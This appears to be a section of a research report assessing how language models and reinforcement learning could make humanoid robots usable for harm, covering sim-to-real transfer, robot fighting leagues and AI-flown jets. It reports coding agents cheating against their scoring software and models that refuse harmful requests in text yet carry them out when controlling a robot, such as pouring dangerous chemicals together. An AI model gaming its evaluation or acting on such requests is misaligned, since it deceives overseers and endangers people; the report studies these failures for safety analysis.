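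A novice may not need demonstrations or a reward. In *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for a humanoid that already had a whole-body controller. At each moment, the program sends the controller ten numbers that set the walking movement, the positions of both hands and the height of the body. The model receives no demonstrations and writes no reward. After a failed attempt, it uses numbers and video frames from that attempt to change the part of the program that seems to be at fault.

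Programs written this way pressed buttons and lifted boxes in simulation, and the team transferred some of them directly to a physical robot. One succeeded in 20 percent of physical trials at first and in 90 percent after three rounds of improvement on the robot. The search costs about ten dollars and takes a few hours, not counting the work of training the controller. The program also needs the positions of objects as input, for instance from external tracking.

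*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to write programs for robot arms in a similar way. The agents cheated in early attempts, so the team had to isolate them from the software that scored their work. Even when agents do the engineering, someone evidently still has to check that a good score is genuine.

Agents also seem to prefer programming to training. Li and colleagues describe a test in which agents could control a robot directly, write a program or train a policy. The agents chose training in only six of 1,489 attempts. So language models may lower the expertise needed to use a robot mainly by avoiding reinforcement learning, except when a task requires a movement the available controller can't perform.

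### Whether the model would refuse

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues found in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) that language models accepted dangerous and violent instructions for robots, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. Current models often refuse harmful requests in conversation, but the drop in refusals that Sun and colleagues measured shows that they may not refuse them when controlling a robot.

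Sun and colleagues' benchmark, RoboHarm, contains five unsafe tasks for a two-armed robot. One is to stab a baby doll. The others, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, look more ordinary but are hazardous because of the objects involved. Sun and colleagues tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the tasks the same and varied only the model's role: giving instructions in text, writing a program, or controlling the robot's grippers or joints from camera images.

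Six of the models then took part in 864 trials on a physical robot. They refused 18 percent of the 612 trials in which they controlled the grippers, close to the 19 percent in simulation. In the other 252 trials, three models controlled the joints and refused 41 percent. The 18 and 41 percent figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol controlled only the grippers and refused none of their 201 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused all the same requests in text.

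Some models misidentified the objects, but this doesn't explain the whole drop. In simulation, the team gave models the same list of objects whether they were planning in text or controlling the robot. The models refused the power-bank task, which involved putting a lithium battery in water, in 68 of 70 samples when asked for a plan in text, but never when controlling the robot. In 21 of 22 trials on the physical robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on two cleaning products that are dangerous to mix, and it still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21.

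The study used one wording per task and few trials for each combination of model and task, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between text and control is too large for this to explain. Refusals in the physical trials depended heavily on the task. Models refused 70 of 118 trials with the doll and none of 120 with a screwdriver and a toaster. They seem to recognise an act that looks violent more readily than one whose danger has to be worked out.

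No published study appears to have measured how often language models refuse to write rewards for harmful robot skills. In RoboHarm's programming condition, models wrote code to pick up and place objects rather than rewards, and the request included the harmful instruction. Because a reward function is text, a model might apply its caution from conversation more reliably when writing one than when moving an arm. This would matter most for a harm-directed reward, which has to include a measurable description of the harm that the model could recognise.

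Requests for movement skills often don't indicate what the robot will be used for. A reward function for walking is the same whether the robot will carry parcels or threaten someone. A model that refused every such request would also refuse to help with ordinary robotics. Better safety training could help a model recognize stated harmful aims, but it can't supply information that the request doesn't contain.

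A model might get more clues that a skill is harmful as a training project goes on, since it sees the simulated task and perhaps videos of the result. In RoboHarm, models also received new information as the robots moved, but only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after a task had begun. In 11 of those 12 cases, the warning sign had been legible in the first image. These were short tasks, and nobody has tested whether a model would stop halfway through a longer training project.

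Refusal also depends on which model someone uses. The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models Wang and colleagues tested, are public, so people can run copies that the provider can't monitor. People also don't need to ask a model for a walking reward, because published ones already work.

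## From the simulator to a physical robot among people

A published walking reward spares an attacker from writing one, but the policy trained with it has only learned to control a simulated robot. A physical robot running the same policy may move less well or fall over immediately. Engineers have narrowed this sim-to-real gap a lot for walking, less for handling objects, and not much for interacting with people.

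### What a simulator gets wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that are easy to confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap, which is the sim-to-real gap proper, is the difference this makes to a particular policy:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

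Here $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the simulator and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ is its return on the physical robot. Transfer doesn't require a perfect simulator. If a policy is robust to the simulator's errors, its performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large.

Motors are a common source of error. Most simulators assume that a motor delivers torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Real motors take time to respond, and their gears add friction and a little play. Firmware between the policy and the motor also filters commands and limits extreme ones. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, manufacturers usually restrict access to this firmware, so engineers can't copy it exactly into the simulation.

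Contact is even harder to simulate. When a foot lands, the sole and the floor deform slightly, and the foot may stick, slip and stick again within one step. Simulators reduce this to a few contact points and a simple friction rule, because a more exact model would be too slow to run millions of times. The approximation is often good enough for walking on a hard floor, but it causes more problems when a robot handles objects.

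On a physical robot, delays and sensor errors can leave the policy acting on outdated or inaccurate readings. Each reading takes time to reach the policy, and each command takes time to reach the joint. Haarnoja and colleagues found that DeepMind's soccer policy, which was supposed to act every 25 milliseconds, often missed that deadline. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each reading, whereas real sensor errors vary with movement, temperature and lighting. A depth camera, for example, tends to lose data at the edges of objects.

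A robot also changes with use, as its joints loosen and its gears wear. The torque a motor can produce falls with the battery's voltage, which simulators rarely model. The soccer robots could play for only a few minutes per charge, and Haarnoja and colleagues attribute this to simulating motors that always produced the requested torque.

Training can make these errors worse when the policy learns to exploit them, which is a form of reward hacking. Small errors also build up, because a slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar position, where its next movement is likely to be worse. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that any kind of gap grows this way once the policy is reacting to the results of its own actions.

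### How much the soccer robots lost

The DeepMind team measured the loss in performance between simulation and the physical robot with a test in which the robot started on the ground and had ten seconds to get up and score. They ran 50 attempts in each setting and also compared individual movements.

| Measure | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in 50 attempts | 35 (70%) | 29 (58%) |
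| Average time to first touch of the ball | 4.6 s | 4.7 s |
| Walking speed | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 183° per second | 163° per second |
| Time to get up | 0.73 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.12 m/s | 2.02 m/s |

The physical robot got up and kicked the ball every time, so it missed goals because of its shooting. It took 28 percent longer to get up than the simulated robot but walked 13 percent faster, so a physical robot doesn't always perform worse than its simulated version.

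Fifty attempts are too few to measure the drop in scoring precisely. The measured drop is 12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −7 to 31. The physical robot may have been as good as the simulated one, or the true drop may have been more than twice the measured one.

These results come from a policy that the team had prepared for transfer to a physical robot. Policies trained without domain randomisation and random pushes fell every one or two steps on the robot and could not score. The team left out both measures together, so the comparison doesn't show their separate effects, but it shows that a policy that plays well in simulation can fail on a physical robot.

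### Measuring the robot

The most direct remedy is to measure the real robot and correct the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. Haarnoja and colleagues did this with a simple test on one motor. They attached a known load, moved it back and forth at different speeds, and adjusted five parameters of the simulated motor, including friction and maximum torque, until the simulated joint moved the same way.

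Their motor model still simulated torque control, although the real motors control voltage. This did little harm when the policy sent target angles, because fast feedback inside each motor corrected most of the difference. But transfer failed when the policy controlled the motor current directly. The choice of what the policy commands can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the simulator.

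Measuring a whole robot takes more equipment. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes fixing the robot's body in the air and moving all its joints at once for 20 to 60 seconds, with a signal that sweeps from low to high frequency. Sensors record hundreds or thousands of readings a second. The legs must not touch the ground or each other, because unmeasured contact forces would distort the result. The test measures the legs and motors well but gives no information about how the feet behave on the ground.

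Recent work has reduced the need for laboratory instruments. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) estimated 60 properties of a Booster K1 humanoid using only the robot's built-in sensors. Forty-four describe the friction and effective inertia of 22 joints, and the other 16 describe how quickly groups of motors respond and how much torque they lose at speed. The simulator corrected with these estimates predicted new movements better than the uncorrected one. Without external cameras, however, the team did not try to estimate the body's mass distribution.

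Good measurements can also make a policy more accurate. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025), policies based on such measurements followed their targets more closely than policies that relied on domain randomisation. The tests used the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid G1.

Measurement requires a physical robot, direct control of its joints and someone who can interpret the data. It also has to be repeated as parts wear. System identification is also limited to correcting effects that the simulator can represent, as *World Translation* (2026) points out. If the simulator treats every joint as rigid, no choice of settings will make it reproduce a joint that flexes.

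### Randomisation and pushes

Domain randomisation needs no data from the real robot. The soccer researchers varied the floor's friction, attached up to half a kilogram to the simulated robot's body, shifted its joint readings by up to 2.9 degrees and delayed its observations by 10 to 50 milliseconds. The software chose new values for each attempt. It also pushed the simulated robot at a random point every one to three seconds, so that the robot learned to recover from disturbances nobody had modelled.

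The team randomised only a few properties, because a policy trained to handle too wide a range of conditions becomes too cautious. For example, a robot trained to walk on ice as well as carpet will take short steps even on carpet. Wider randomisation therefore makes the robot more robust but slower and less agile.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, identify a more basic limit. They show that changing a simulator's settings has the same effect as leaving the settings alone and adding extra torques to the joints:

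$$\tau_{\text{policy}}+d(s,p)=\tau_{\text{motion}}+\tau_{\text{gravity}}+\tau_{\text{ground}}$$

Every term is a torque at the joints. On the left, $\tau_{\text{policy}}$ is the torque the policy outputs, and $d(s,p)$ is the disturbance that has the same effect as the randomised settings $p$ when the simulation is in state $s$. The right side gives the torques needed to move the robot's parts, hold them up against gravity and balance the contact forces from the ground under the default settings.

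The equation shows why randomisation can fail however wide its ranges are. The simulator's formulas determine what form the disturbance $d$ can take. If the real conditions differ from the simulation in a way these formulas don't cover, such as soft ground, no combination of settings produces the right disturbance, and the policy is never trained on it.

Cha and colleagues therefore generate the disturbance with a small neural network that receives the state of the simulated robot and outputs extra torques for its joints and a force on its body. They give this network new random weights at the start of each attempt and never train it, so the robot faces a different and fairly complicated disturbance every time. Half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, which the team found necessary for learning a proper gait.

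The team compared this method with domain randomisation and with a simpler method that adds random forces. In simulation, they first tested the policies across the ranges of conditions that domain randomisation had used in training, then widened those ranges by 10 percent and varied the friction further. In a separate test, they added springs to the joints, which none of the policies had been trained with.

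| Simulated test | Domain randomisation | Random forces | Network disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, original ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Success, wider ranges | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Speed with springs in the joints (0.8 m/s requested) | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The policies then ran on TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. All three methods produced policies that walked on the laboratory's uneven, slippery floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with domain randomisation fell. Some of the policies trained with random forces crossed the mat, as did all of those trained with network disturbances.

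The mat test involved only a few policies from each method, at a slow walk of 0.4 metres per second, and the team was evaluating its own method. Still, the result matters for how quickly the gap may close, because the method needs no measurements from the real robot beyond those used to set up the simulator, and it made a large humanoid stable on a surface not included in its training.

### Learning from the real robot

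Engineers can also record the real robot and learn a correction from the difference. In *ASAP* (2025), the team replayed recorded actions in the simulator, where the simulated robot soon drifted away from what the real one had done. A second policy then learned what to add to each action to keep the two together:

$$s_{t+1}=f^{\text{sim}}(s_t,\;a_t+\Delta a_t)$$

The simulator $f^{\text{sim}}$ calculates the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$, the recorded action $a_t$ and the learned correction $\Delta a_t$. The correction makes the simulator behave more like the real robot and therefore better for training.

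A correction fitted to a few recordings may be wrong for other movements. *Contact-UAN* (2026) reduces this risk by basing the correction only on how well each joint follows its commands, and by using the same correction for joints with identical motors. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a smaller correction network, with two layers of eight and four units, that adjusts the motors' torque using only recent joint positions and speeds.

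The main drawback is that the robot must already work well enough to produce useful recordings. *Contact-UAN* first trained a walking policy with domain randomisation, then ran it on the robot to collect data. Learned corrections can improve a skill that partly transfers, but they don't help much with one that fails on its first step.

Some policies adapt while they run. Aljalbout and colleagues describe rapid motor adaptation, in which a network learns in simulation to summarise properties of the robot and its surroundings, such as friction, that no sensor measures directly. On the real robot, the network infers these properties from recent movements, and the policy adjusts to them. The policy needs no further training, but it can adapt only to the kinds of variation included in the simulation.

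Engineers can also continue training on the physical robot. In *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026), a Booster T1 humanoid began with an unsteady policy, which the team had trained without most of the usual penalties on energy use. After 80 to 590 seconds of practice on the real robot, it stood straighter and walked more smoothly. That is little practice, but a few more penalties in simulation might have prevented the poor gait.

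Falls are the obvious danger of practising on hardware. *SLowRL* (2026) adds a recovery policy that takes over when the robot is in danger, and changes only a small part of the main policy. On a Unitree Go2, this shortened further training by 46.5 percent compared with a standard method and almost eliminated safety violations. But the Go2 has four legs, so it is much less likely to fall than a humanoid. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) trained a humanoid in the real world, but relied on specially designed hardware.

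All of these remedies correct the model of the robot and the ground beneath it. None of them makes a simulated person more realistic.

### From 3.5 kilograms to 100

Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider the problems of larger robots. TOCABI is about three and a half times as tall as their OP3 and 29 times as heavy. If both robots have their center of mass at the same fraction of their height, TOCABI releases roughly 100 times as much energy when it falls from standing. Printed bumpers helped the small robots survive repeated falls on rubber tiles. A failed test with a large robot can require an expensive repair, so engineers can afford fewer failures.

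Greater height makes balancing easier, because a tall robot topples more slowly than a short one, just as a broom is easier to balance on a hand than a pencil is. The time scales with the square root of height, so TOCABI has nearly twice as long as the OP3 to correct a mistake, and a given delay is less serious. However, TOCABI's motors are harder to simulate. With their 100-to-1 gears, little of what happens at the joint reaches the motor, and the motor's response is less predictable.

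Low weight doesn't guarantee transfer either. Spraggett's robot weighed only 2.3 kg, but its skills failed to transfer, which he attributes to large differences between the simulation and reality. The quality of the simulator and the training seems to matter at least as much as the robot's size.

Later work shows that walking policies can transfer well to larger robots. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a humanoid trained only in simulation ran at up to 2.5 metres per second, climbed onto platforms 32 cm high and crossed gaps 50 cm wide. It walked over stairs and flat ground for four minutes without falling or needing help. The paper also shows it slipping and falling after stepping on the edge of a stair.

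*SSR* (2026) reports a longer test, in which an AgiBot X2 humanoid walked 1.3 km through an industrial park in 40 minutes, over several kinds of ground, without a misstep. It also stayed stable on perforated flooring, a slippery trolley and movable pallets, which were not part of its training. The team repeated its laboratory tests with a full-size humanoid, the DEEP Robotics DR02, and again reports high success rates. This is good evidence that reliable walking isn't limited to small robots or to a single model.

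The robots moved slowly in most of these tests. The industrial-park route works out at an average of 0.54 metres per second, TOCABI's fastest forward target on hardware was 0.5, and DeepMind's 51 cm robot walked at 0.57. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that moving slowly makes transfer easier because the robot becomes less sensitive to delays and modelling errors. The humanoid in *Hiking in the Wild* reached 2.5 metres per second, so faster movements can transfer too, but there is less evidence on how reliably they do.

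Handling objects is further behind. *RESET* (2026) tested programs developed in simulation on four physical robots. Three robots with fixed bases succeeded in 210 of 240 trials (88 percent). The Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded in 13 of 40 (32.5 percent), compared with 84 percent in simulation on the same tasks. The robots ran written programs, not policies learned from reward, so reinforcement learning can't have caused the drop. Part of it could be because a humanoid has to balance while it reaches, or because its camera moves with its body.

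### What the robots could see for themselves

Many laboratories still avoid the problem of perception by using external cameras, as the teams behind DeepMind's soccer robots and the boxing G1s did. The humanoid in *SUGAR* (2026) carried out six object-handling tasks and resumed them when someone moved the object. Motion capture supplied the positions, so these results don't show that the robot could find the object by itself.

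Robots no longer need this help to cross terrain. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid crossed stepping stones, stairs, gaps and balance beams using only its own depth camera and body sensors. It succeeded in 37 of 40 trials with no adjustment after training in simulation. Depth images transfer better than colour ones because they leave out lighting, texture and colour, which are hard to simulate convincingly.

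Colour images can also work as input. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a humanoid learned in simulation to open doors using colour images from its own camera. Training in widely varied simulated scenes produced a policy that kept the handle in view, stayed balanced while going through the doorway and recovered when the camera pointed the wrong way.

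Skills that involve small moving objects are harder to transfer to a physical robot. In Jin and colleagues' penalty tests, which used the robot's own depth camera, the simulated robot scored in 95, 96 and 56 percent of attempts from the easy, medium and hard positions, and the physical robot scored in 68, 57 and 55 percent. The comparison is rough because the starting positions were not identical, but the success rate fell far more on the easy and medium shots than on the hard ones. The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to blocked views, missing data and imperfect simulation of the depth camera.

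Varied examples are easier to produce in simulation than in the real world, and this variety can compensate for some of these problems. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model to walk to a table and move objects. Trained only on simulated examples, the model completed 43.3 percent of the physical tasks, about as many as when it was trained on the same number of real examples. When the robot's starting point, the table and the objects were moved, a model trained on a larger and more varied simulated set succeeded in 69 percent of trials, compared with 23 percent for the one trained on real examples.

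None of these tests required the robot to recognise people or predict what they would do. A staircase stays still and a kicked ball follows simple physics, but people turn, hide behind furniture and change their minds. Ordinary detection software can find people in images, but a policy would need more than that to respond sensibly to how they move.

### How simulators represent people

In published work on robot soccer and boxing, self-play opponents are robots of the same type as the learner, so the policy learns nothing specific about human bodies or behaviour.

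Aljalbout and colleagues write that human behaviour depends on context and is often irrational, so simulated people typically follow preset movements and react to the robot in basic ways. A policy may then learn to exploit reactions that real people don't have. Policies can exploit flaws in simulated friction in the same way, but for human behaviour there is no equation to correct.

Research on care robots has gone furthest in simulating physical contact with people. *Assistive Gym* (2019) models people with a range of body shapes, weights and impairments. The robots' success rate rose by 30.4 percent on average when the simulated people could move to help with a task. This shows that human movement makes a large difference to what a robot learns, but a test in simulation can't show whether the movement was realistic.

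*Assistive VR Gym* (2020), a follow-up project, checked this with real people, who used virtual reality to enter the simulation and interact with robots trained with simulated people. The researchers found that their human models did not adequately represent the mechanics of real bodies. After they improved the models and retrained the robots, the new policies performed much better. No one had noticed the error while the robots practised only with simulated people, even though the tasks were familiar and the people were trying to help.

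*Habitat 3.0* (2023) simulates people as a robot's housemates rather than its patients. The simulated people vary in appearance and movement, and robots learn to follow them through a home or help them tidy it. Volunteers can also control the human figures with a keyboard and mouse or in virtual reality, which tests how the robots respond to real human decisions. Because the robot and the home are still virtual, these tests reveal more about cooperation than about physical contact.

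*GenPHRI* (2026) cites robot controllers that learned to dress people in simulation and then worked in reality, despite flexible clothing and moving arms. Simulated people can evidently be accurate enough for some slow tasks in which the person cooperates. Simulating a new care task normally requires working out the person's posture, how the robot should touch them and the layout of the scene. *GenPHRI* generates these from a written description, which reduces the work but doesn't establish that the simulated body responds as a real one would.

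*Beyond Heuristics* (2026) reports that even leading projects choose the constants describing contact between a robot and a simulated human body by trial and error or by what looks right, without basing them on measured movement or checking how much they vary between people. It also reports that no earlier work had tested whether such contact models make the simulated body respond in a biomechanically correct way. Its own method addresses walking-assistance robots, which are strapped to a person and move with them.

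For objects, by contrast, researchers can check a simulator quite thoroughly. *RESET* reconstructed the starting layout of each physical trial in simulation and ran the same program there. The simulated and real outcomes agreed in 95 percent of 80 trials on one robot and 90 percent on another. Once a simulator has passed such a test, engineers can use it to make improvements without checking every one on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that without this kind of agreement, a change that helps in simulation may have unpredictable effects in reality.

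Care researchers have validated parts of a few models of people who are sitting, being dressed or walking with support. They have not validated models of how someone would respond to a robot trained to harm them, and have no reason to. A high score against a simulated person would therefore be weak evidence of what the policy would do to a real one.

### Reliable enough for what

Moving a heavy robot around is quickly getting easier. Engineers can measure a humanoid with its own sensors, train it to tolerate soft ground that the simulator doesn't model, and expect it to handle stairs using its own camera. Someone who downloaded a walking policy for a common robot would benefit from much of this work without repeating it. Someone designing a new skill would still have to do some of it, especially for a robot that others haven't studied.

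Other difficulties mostly affect how often a skill works. A low battery weakens the robot, worn joints make it less accurate and a dropped camera frame may cause it to miss. These faults are serious in a commercial household robot, which must work nearly every time, for years, in unfamiliar homes. A success rate of 58 percent would be far too low, and one bad accident could end the business.

A robot skill can be far too unreliable to sell and still be dangerous, because someone who wants to cause harm may need it to work only once. For example, a soccer robot that scores on 58 percent of its attempts has a 93 percent chance of scoring at least once in three attempts, if the attempts are independent. Unreliability can also add to the danger, because a 100 kg machine that loses its balance may injure a bystander.

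Low reliability still hinders an attacker. A humanoid that falls may break or need someone to stand it up again, and a policy that fails on its first step, as the soccer policies trained without randomisation did, can't do much. A sim-to-real gap that large stops a skill completely, while a smaller one only makes it less likely to succeed.

The lack of realistic simulated people is the part of the sim-to-real gap that has shrunk least, and it matters most for a policy that has to pursue or respond to a person by itself. Nobody has shown that a skill learned against simulated opponents works against an unwilling person, and good results on stairs, balls and doors are not evidence that it would. But the evidence doesn't rule out such a skill. Robots trained with imperfect models of people have learned to dress them, and a crude skill may not need a good model.

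## Who would choose this route, and what else they could do

Someone who wanted to use a robot to hurt people might not need to train it. Training by reward adds to the risk only if it makes an attack possible that wasn't before, or makes one cheaper or easier to repeat. Whether it does depends on the alternatives and on who is choosing between them.

### The alternatives in general terms

A person can steer a robot directly or use movements its maker supplied. A simpler machine may also be enough. The table gives a rough comparison for any task, from carrying a box to playing soccer.

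| Option | Skill needed | Cost beyond the robot | Time before use | Main limits on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person steers a humanoid | Practice at the controls | Control equipment and an operator for each robot | Short, if the control software exists | The operator's view, timing and connection to the robot |
| The maker's built-in movements | Little | Little | Almost none | A fixed set of movements, which someone still has to select |
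| A simpler machine | Varies, often little | Often far cheaper than a humanoid altogether | Varies | Can't go everywhere a person can, but needn't balance on two legs |
| A new policy trained by reward | Robotics and machine learning | Computing, testing and repairs | Minutes of computing for published walking, far longer for a new skill | The sim-to-real gap, and perception if nobody steers |

Every option that uses a humanoid includes the price of the robot. The EngineAI T800, which has been used in several fighting contests, costs about $50,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *$50,000 T800 robot decapitates fellow android in world's first robotics MMA fight*). Training a new policy doesn't reduce this cost, and falls during testing can add to it.

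Steering a humanoid has become much easier because the operator no longer has to keep it upright. Łysoń (2026), in *Roboty okładają się pięściami i ostrzami na ringu. Ludzie tylko trzymali kontroler*, compares it to a fighting game, in which a player presses the kick button without thinking about the character's balance. He was writing about REK 2.1, a San Francisco contest where people directed humanoids with console-style controllers.

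A policy trained by reward in simulation usually keeps the robot balanced, but the operator handles the seeing, aiming and timing, which are harder to train.

Using a robot's built-in movements takes even less work, because the buyer doesn't need to train them. EngineAI advertises that its T800 robot can throw uppercuts, do spinning kicks and get up quickly after a fall (Zhang, 2026, *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on*).

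Simpler machines don't have to balance, which may be one reason the fixed-base robots in the *RESET* tests did much better than the humanoid. A humanoid's shape helps with stairs, doors and tools made for people, but it adds needless difficulty to a task that involves none of these.

### Who controls the fighting robots

Robot fighting contests show what capable teams do when they have a strong humanoid, engineers and a reason to win. EngineAI launched one such league, the Ultimate Robot Knock-out Legend (URKL), in Shenzhen in February 2026. Macao News (2026) reports that the company supplies the robots for free and that the winner receives a belt worth 10 million yuan, about $1.44 million. All 32 teams use the same robot, the T800, which is 1.73 metres tall and weighs 75 kg, so they compete mainly on software and operation.

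The league relies heavily on motion capture. In the simulated qualifying round, EngineAI's *Competition Rules* (2026) offered full marks in two categories only to teams that trained one movement on the organiser's recordings and another on their own. A second review, if held, gave up to 20 of its 95 points for matching the joint positions and speeds in official boxing data. For the basic punches and kicks in the hardware qualifier, teams had to train on the official data alone. Because the rules don't let teams try to train these movements without recordings, the league can't show whether robots could learn them that way.

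The rules are much less strict about who or what makes the decisions in a match. In the knockout stage, teams may use remote control, teleoperation or an autonomous policy. EngineAI's *Competition Overview* requires every team to name a primary operator.

On the opening night in July, a kick knocked off one robot's head, and the robot kept fighting without the sensors in its head. EngineAI presented this as proof of durability. The incident doesn't show that the robot could fight by itself, since losing those sensors matters less if a person at the ringside is watching the opponent and controlling the robot. Zhang doesn't report who or what controlled it.

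The evidence of autonomy is stronger for the league's event in Shanghai on 19 September. 狄 (2026), in *机器人格斗城市巡回赛在沪上演*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes two T800s that walked into the cage by themselves, tracked each other's position and movement, and chose their own actions. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots battle it out in Shanghai* (2026) also attributes every move to AI. Neither report names the teams or measures how well the robots fought, and both read like promotion. Still, both directly claim that the robots fought autonomously before a crowd, so a person may not be controlling every humanoid that fights in a ring.

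Freestyle fighting became an official event at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, and people did much of the controlling. Global Times' *The 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to start in Beijing in August* reported in advance that nearly all competitive events had to be fully autonomous. But Beijing Daily's *世界人形机器人运动会｜机器人自由搏击高度还原真人规则* (2026), which quotes the fighting event's technical representative, lists remote, semi-automatic and fully autonomous control as permitted options for the 53 teams. For the first time at the Games, people could also control a fighting robot by wearing a motion-capture suit.

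Accounts from the ring are consistent with the more permissive rules. An operator from Peking University, himself a boxer, told Global Times (2026) that judging distance and timing was much like boxing in person. The winning team in the 58 kg class had trained its robot's punches, turns and footwork on extensive motion-capture data. Chen Jing, an analyst at a technology research institute, told the newspaper that truly autonomous freestyle fighting was still some way off. The Shanghai event took place less than four weeks later, so either his judgement was soon out of date or he had a higher standard of autonomy in mind than Xinhua did. None of these reports gives the number of teams in Beijing that fought without an operator.

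The organisers of the Games have had to give teams an incentive to compete without a human operator. At the first Games in 2025, people operated the Unitree H1 robots that won the 1,500 and 400 metres, according to The Robot Report. In the 100 metres, an autonomous robot crossed the line third but won because the rules multiplied autonomous robots' times by 0.8. In 2026, scenario events such as industrial tasks gave autonomous results full weight and teleoperated results half. These incentives suggest that autonomy was not yet the easier way to win.

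Other organisers advertise that humans control the robots. Shenzhen Bowen Media Infotech's press release *ARC Stages Singapore's First Full-Sized Humanoid Fight Night* (2026) describes professional fighters in motion-capture suits controlling G1s and T800s in real time. In the Shenzhen qualifiers, motion capture instead supplied training data, which matters more to anyone who wants a robot to move well without a person in a suit.

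Teams generally use trained policies for movement and often leave the tactics to a person. This is good evidence that having a person steer is the easier way to get a humanoid to respond to an opponent. It is weaker evidence of what an attacker would prefer, because a contest operator can stand beside the ring with a clear view and has no reason to stay away.

The contests also show that these machines often fail. The Shenzhen rules give a fallen robot 30 seconds to get up, followed by three minutes for repairs or replacement, and let each team register three robots for a match. Boston 25 News' *2,000 humanoid robots take part in robot olympics* (2026) reports that some runners at the Games tripped and broke apart and some caught fire. It also quotes the roboticist Michael Milford, who called the robots capable in "very specific and somewhat contrived events". A robot that performs well on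 a flat mat with a repair crew nearby may not last long elsewhere.

### When the opponent is a person

Liu Yiliang, a member of the Peking University team, told Global Times that humanoids could already serve as boxing sparring partners to some extent. He considers safety the larger obstacle to bouts between robots and people. Most of a robot's body is rigid, so it can hit hard even if it weighs no more than its human opponent. Before sparring becomes practical, engineers have to teach robots to interact safely with people without losing strength or mobility, but an attacker could skip that work.

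A staged bout in San Francisco went ahead despite this concern. Kiến Thức's *Robot hình người lần đầu bước vào lồng đấu với người* describes a match between a T800 and Frankie LaPenna, an internet entertainer, in which the robot's blows knocked him back several times. A person controlled the robot remotely, so the bout shows that a humanoid can strike a person hard under human direction, but not that a robot learned to harm people. LaPenna had also agreed to take part and walked towards the robot, so the operator didn't have to pursue someone trying to get away.

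### Fighter aircraft trained by reward

States can pay for the engineers, computing and testing that an individual lacks. Military aircraft provide the clearest evidence that states can transfer combat behaviour learned from reward in simulation to a real machine.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a simulator contest in 2020 under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the developers did not train their agents on pilots' records of earlier engagements. The agents learned air combat without demonstrations, through reinforcement learning over what the programme's manager called "billions" of simulations.

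The simulations contained no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent could win with manoeuvres that would have broken a real jet. The developers added structural limits before the live flights. DeepMind's soccer team had run into the same problem on a small scale when its robots broke their knee gears.

In December 2022, four groups of developers flew their AI agents on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The agents faced simulated opponents and carried simulated weapons. The flights had no major problems but revealed some differences from the simulation, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Because the X-62A could run the software directly, the programme skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft and saved at least a year.

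The first dogfight against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023, three years after the simulated victory. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres before letting the agent attack. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software that affected flight safety. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off at any time, but never had to during the dogfights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that engineers retrained the agents daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. The flights show that the agents could fly safely in a dogfight, but not how well they fought, because the programme's manager declined to reveal who won.

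The European company Helsing (2025) reports a much shorter schedule. It trained an agent called Centaur by self-play and flew it on a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea in May and June 2025. It claims that Centaur gains decades of simulated experience in as little as 24 hours, and that the project took less than six months from conception to flight. Helsing counts those months from when it began defining the scenario to be flown, and it may have built much of its training system earlier. The Gripen's software was also designed to accept new programs quickly.

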